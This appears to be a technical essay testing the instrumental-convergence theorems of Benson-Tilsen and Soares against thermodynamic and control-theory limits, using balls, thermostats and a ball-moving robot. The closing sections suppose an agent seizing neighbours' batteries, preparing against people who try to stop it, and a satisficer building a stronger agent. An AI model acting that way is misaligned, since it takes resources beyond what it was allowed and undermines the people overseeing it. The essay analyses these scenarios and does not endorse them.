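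Now suppose that the first ball tilts the second track whenever it is in cell 5, so that the second ball rolls to its own cell 5 from any cell. There are still 36 pairs of cells, but only three attractors remain, with basins of 9, 9 and 18 configurations. The tracks are no longer independent regions, because the configuration space still splits into two parts but the dynamics don't.

Basins that split neatly between the two balls don't prove that the balls are independent either. If the first ball only slowed the second one down, all four basins would stay the same. But the delay could matter to a plan that needs energy by a certain step, and basins don't show timing. A modeller therefore has to check the laws of motion directly.

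Real regions also affect one another, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares concede, but physics is local, so an influence takes time to cross a distance. Heat takes roughly three weeks to spread through a metre of soil and roughly six years to spread through ten metres, because the time grows with the square of the distance. Two buried tanks ten metres apart are therefore nearly independent for a plan that lasts a month, but not for one that lasts decades. Water and wind travel faster, so how long two regions stay nearly independent depends on the fastest channel that matters to the plan.

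Near independence can be enough. Let u again be the best result the agent can get without a region's resources, and v the result it can get with them. Suppose leaks change the value of any strategy by at most ε and don't interrupt the supply of resources. At worst, the strategy that uses the region loses ε and one that leaves it alone gains ε. So if v − u > 2ε, every optimal strategy still draws on the region.

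### Targets that link several parts

The theorems also require the total value to be a sum over regions. Flint's house does not meet this requirement if its walls and roof count as separate regions. If a finished house is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, the finished house and the empty site are worth 1 in total, while the walls alone and the roof alone are worth 0 in total. These totals would be equal if value were a sum over regions.

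The same problem affects every target set that depends on more than one region. Suppose improving region 1 can raise the value, and so can improving region 2. If the value were a sum over regions, each improvement would add the same amount whatever the state of the other region. Since the only possible values are 0 and 1, each improvement would have to add 1, and making both would give a value of 2, which is impossible.

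One could instead count correctly placed bricks, which does give a sum, but that is a different goal. With enough bricks for one house and two building sites, two half-built houses would score as well as a complete one.

Merging regions works better, as it did for the two halves of the vase, and here the merged region is the building site. As Daniel C points out, the raw materials for a house may start scattered across many places and still end up in one narrow configuration. The quarry and the forest can remain separate regions, and the builders are indifferent to them if only the finished house counts.

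This makes theorem 2's third condition, that v is greater than u, easy to check. Each number is either 0 or 1, so the condition holds only if the builders can't finish the house with what is on the site but could finish it with a surplus from elsewhere. Flint's builders already have all the supplies they need, so u is 1, the condition fails, and the theorem gives them no reason to take anything from outside.

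### Energy as a shared stock

Energy is the most natural candidate for a resource that an agent can use anywhere, because almost every process needs it and none destroys it. But much of it is in forms that can do little work. If a hot spring is at 350 kelvin and its surroundings are at 300, even a perfect engine does work equal to only 1 − 300/350, or about 14%, of the heat it draws from the spring.

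Transport causes further losses. Suppose a fraction η of the energy survives each trip between an agent's base and a distant site, and a solar panel at the site takes energy E to build and later yields gE. The agent has to send E/η and gets back ηgE, so it gains only if g is greater than 1/η². If 80% survives each trip, the panel must yield more than 1.56 times the energy used to build it. A site can therefore produce a surplus locally and still be no cheap lunch for an agent based elsewhere.

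Storing energy also has drawbacks. A battery that loses 2% of its charge each month loses more than a fifth of it in a year, and a robot that carries a larger battery uses more energy to move. So Benson-Tilsen and Soares's assumption that resources are never detrimental holds only approximately.

This matters much more for theorem 1 than for theorem 2. The strategy in theorem 1 that collects an unneeded surplus is optimal only if the agent loses nothing by collecting and storing it. Theorem 2 still holds with such losses, as long as v remains above u after they are subtracted. So whether the theorems apply to a physical system depends almost entirely on whether the system has a use for the surplus.

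### The entropy cost of reaching a target

Any system that brings many starting configurations to a few end points has at least one use for resources. A closed system preserves the volume of any set of its exact states, so one part can become more concentrated only if another part spreads out.

Entropy measures how spread out a system is. If a system is equally likely to be in any of W exact states, its entropy is k ln W, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Suppose that it starts anywhere in a basin of volume W₁ with equal probability, and ends anywhere in a target set of volume W₂ with equal probability. Its entropy falls by

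k ln(W₁/W₂),

and the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much. If they take it up as heat at temperature T, the heat is at least kT ln(W₁/W₂).

Each halving of the volume therefore requires at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) gives the same minimum, known as the Landauer bound, for erasing one bit of computer memory. Erasing a bit is a small case of convergence because it maps two possible starting states to one.

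A million halvings require at least 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules. Lifting a one-milligram grain of sand by a millimetre takes over three million times that minimum.

This minimum matters little for large objects, as a rough estimate for a house shows. Suppose that 10,000 bricks lie anywhere in a space of 1,000 cubic metres, and each must end up in one particular cubic centimetre. Each brick has a billion possible places, and narrowing these to one takes about 30 halvings, or about 300,000 for all the bricks. The minimum heat is then about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, while lifting the bricks by two metres takes about 600,000 joules if each weighs three kilograms.

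The energy required is substantial only if the target constrains individual molecules. In *Do-Divergence*, a post about Maxwell's demon, moving n molecules of gas into one half of a box corresponds to n bits. For the molecules in about 25 litres of air, this takes at least about 1,700 joules at 300 kelvin.

A system may not need to gather any energy to meet this energy requirement. A one-kilogram ball that rolls downhill and comes to rest one metre lower gives off about ten joules of heat, far more than the minimum for narrowing down its position. This energy comes from the ball's initial height, so the ball needs surroundings that can absorb the heat, but it doesn't need supplies from another region.

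### Control by measurement

A robot that carries a ball to a chosen spot can't rely on the slope to do the work. It has to find out where the ball is. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare controllers that measure the system with controllers that act without looking. They prove that

entropy removed with measurement ≤ the most that can be removed without it + information gathered,

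with all three quantities in bits. In their simplest example, a controller can either leave a bit alone or flip it. Acting blindly, it can't make the bit any more predictable. If it reads the bit first, it can always set it to 0, so one bit of information removes up to one bit of entropy.

A longer track works the same way. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, Touchette and Lloyd analyse a controller that measures an object's position to within a certain distance and then shifts the object by the measured amount. If a ball may be anywhere on a track 1,024 millimetres long and the sensor resolves one millimetre, the reading contains ten bits. The robot can then place the ball within a target one millimetre wide, but not within a narrower one.

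Some surroundings reduce entropy without any measurement. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, describes a system that turns every string of five bits into the same string, whatever the controller does. This removes up to five bits of entropy even if the controller has no information. A ball in a valley is similar, so convergence alone doesn't show that anything in the system has gathered information.

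The blind controller in this comparison has to be the best one across all starting distributions, including those in which the starting state is certain. *Proof Explained* describes surroundings in which a correct guess at a five-bit string produces 00000, and a wrong guess produces one of the other 31 strings at random. Suppose that four strings are equally likely at the start. A controller that reads the string gathers two bits and removes two bits of entropy. A blind guess is wrong three times out of four and raises the entropy by about 2.5 bits. If the blind term were −2.5, adding the two bits gathered would give a limit of −0.5, which the controller that reads the string exceeds. But a blind controller that starts with a known string can keep the entropy at zero, so the blind term is zero and the limit is two bits.

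Information also takes up resources. The robot has to store its ten-bit reading and, if it is to use the memory again, eventually erase it. Erasing it at the Landauer bound takes about 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Computers use about a billion times the minimum, according to Chattopadhyay and colleagues, which would bring the energy to about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ joules. The sizes of the basin and the target limit how much information the robot needs, and widening the basin a thousandfold adds only about ten bits.

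#### Faster convergence

The Landauer bound applies to processes that have unlimited time. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, calculate the least work needed to erase a bit within a time τ. They represent the bit by a particle that can be on either side of a barrier. Let t₀ be the variance of the particle's position divided by its diffusion coefficient, which is roughly the time it would take to wander across the device. The least work, in units of kT, is between

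ln 2 + t₀/(2τ) and ln 2 + 2t₀/τ.

If τ equals t₀, this is between 1.2 and 2.7, compared with 0.7 for a very slow process. If τ is a tenth of t₀, it is between 5.7 and 20.7. In three earlier experiments with slow erasure, the extra energy used was three to six times the minimum.

Halving the time doubles the extra energy required, and in this model more energy can always shorten the time further. A goal with a fixed deadline therefore requires only a limited amount of energy, while more energy always helps with a goal that gives more credit the sooner the system arrives.

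#### Staying at the target

A system that noise keeps pushing away from its target needs repeated correction. Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues (2026) prove in *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* that a controller must gather information at least as fast as the system's entropy would start to rise if the control stopped. This minimum can be zero if the target is no narrower than the spread the system settles into by itself. For example, a marble that jitters slightly at the bottom of a bowl needs no controller unless the goal is to reduce the jitter.

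One of their examples is a bit that flips at random, once a second on average. To keep it at 0 for a share ρ of the time, the controller must gather at least (2ρ − 1) log₂(ρ/(1 − ρ)) bits of information per second. The last column of the table assumes that the controller erases every bit it gathers, using the minimum energy allowed by the Landauer bound.

| Share of time at 0 | Minimum information (bits per second) | Minimum power at 300 K (watts) |
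|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.49 | 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 90% | 2.5 | 7.3 × 10⁻²¹ |
| 99% | 6.5 | 1.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 99.9999% | 19.9 | 5.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |

Each additional nine in ρ adds about 3.3 bits per second, so the required rate grows slowly but without limit as ρ approaches 100%. The total also grows for as long as the controller has to hold the target. Even so, the minimum energy for holding it for a year at 99.9999% is only 1.8 × 10⁻¹² joules.

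Unstable targets need continual measurement too. Touchette and Lloyd simulated about 10,000 trajectories of the logistic map, a simple equation whose solutions can behave chaotically. Near one of the target points, small differences in position grew by about half at each step. Their theorem therefore implies that a controller could hold the system only within an interval at least 1.5 times as wide as its sensor's resolution. The simulated controller came close to this limit but did not exceed it.

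### From robustness to expansion

Spare parts, stored energy and protection all help a system withstand disturbances. A robust optimizing system must still have something to gain, and be able to act to gain it, before Theorem 2 supports the conclusion that it will try to gather more of these resources.

#### The thermostat

Suppose a house loses 100 watts of heat for each degree of difference between inside and outside. A 3-kilowatt heater can hold it at 20 degrees as long as the outside temperature is at least −10. If it never gets colder than that and the heater never fails, the thermostat always reaches its target. A second heater adds nothing, so v can't exceed u and theorem 2's third condition fails.

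The argument for expansion relies on the fact that heaters fail. Suppose that each heater fails on 1% of nights, independently of the others, and that any one of them can keep the house warm. One heater succeeds on 99% of nights, two on 99.99% and three on 99.9999%. Each additional heater raises the chance of success, so v is greater than u however many there already are. Theorem 2 covers outcomes that are certain, but the same inequality applies to probabilities of success if the surplus is sure to arrive and chance events in one region don't affect another.

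*Superintelligence 12*, a set of notes on a chapter by Bostrom, applies this reasoning to an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. By this reasoning, once the agent seems to have made them, becoming more certain that there really are ten is always more valuable than stopping. But a recount serves that goal only if the agent could correct a mistake. If it finds only nine and has no wire left and no way to get more, it can't make a tenth.

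The gains also shrink quickly. If the owner of the house values a warm night at ten pounds, the second heater is worth about ten pence a night and the third about a tenth of a penny. An owner with other uses for the money soon stops buying heaters, but an agent that cares only about the temperature stops only when buying another heater would make a warm room less likely.

An actual thermostat doesn't face this choice, because it can turn the heater on or off but has no action that would obtain another one. The argument for expansion applies to an agent that has more actions and chooses among them to make a warm room as likely as possible. That agent could have the same target set as the thermostat, so the target set doesn't determine whether a system will gather resources.

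A system that gathers resources also won't necessarily keep gathering them without limit. A tree takes in water, light and minerals as it approaches its target set, and it needs some of them to stay alive afterwards. But the difficulty of moving sugars up and down the trunk limits how tall it can grow.

#### The ball-moving robot

Flint's robot has more options than a thermostat, because it can lift the ball over a barrier. If the ball weighs a kilogram, lifting it over a one-metre barrier takes at least 9.8 joules, so a battery that can deliver 1,000 joules of lifting work is enough for about a hundred barriers. Suppose the only barriers are branches that occasionally fall across the slope. The robot can estimate how many it is likely to meet, and a modest energy reserve will cover nearly every case. Once the ball is at the bottom and nothing is likely to move it, more batteries make almost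 no difference.

The strongest argument for expansion is that someone may be trying to stop the robot. A person who keeps adding barriers can exhaust any fixed reserve. The energy the robot needs then depends on how much that person can do and is no longer limited by the size of the target, even though placing the ball requires the same small entropy change as before. The opponent could also attack the robot itself, so spare robots and guarded memory would help. A robot that has to succeed against every such attempt may have a use for almost any resource.

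But taking resources can create opponents. Suppose the robot has a 1% chance of running out of energy, and taking its neighbours' batteries would reduce this to 0.1%. If the neighbours would then disable it 2% of the time, its chance of success would fall from 99% to about 97.9%, so it would do better to leave the batteries alone. If the neighbours could do nothing, taking the batteries would raise its chance to 99.9%. For the same reason, Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it reasonable to expect a machine to trade with people only if it isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole.

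The exact goal also affects what the robot has reason to prepare for. If the ball only has to be at the bottom at noon today, the robot has no reason to prepare for tomorrow's barriers, although it may still use whatever it can collect before noon. If the ball has to stay there for as long as possible, the robot always has a later threat to prepare for.

The robot could instead be a satisficer that accepts any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It already meets that standard with its original battery, so it doesn't need its neighbours' batteries. But if nobody can stop it, taking them also meets the standard, and the rule doesn't favour the more modest plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that satisficing would make a system safe, because one sure way to meet such a threshold is to build a second, powerful agent that pursues the goal without limit.
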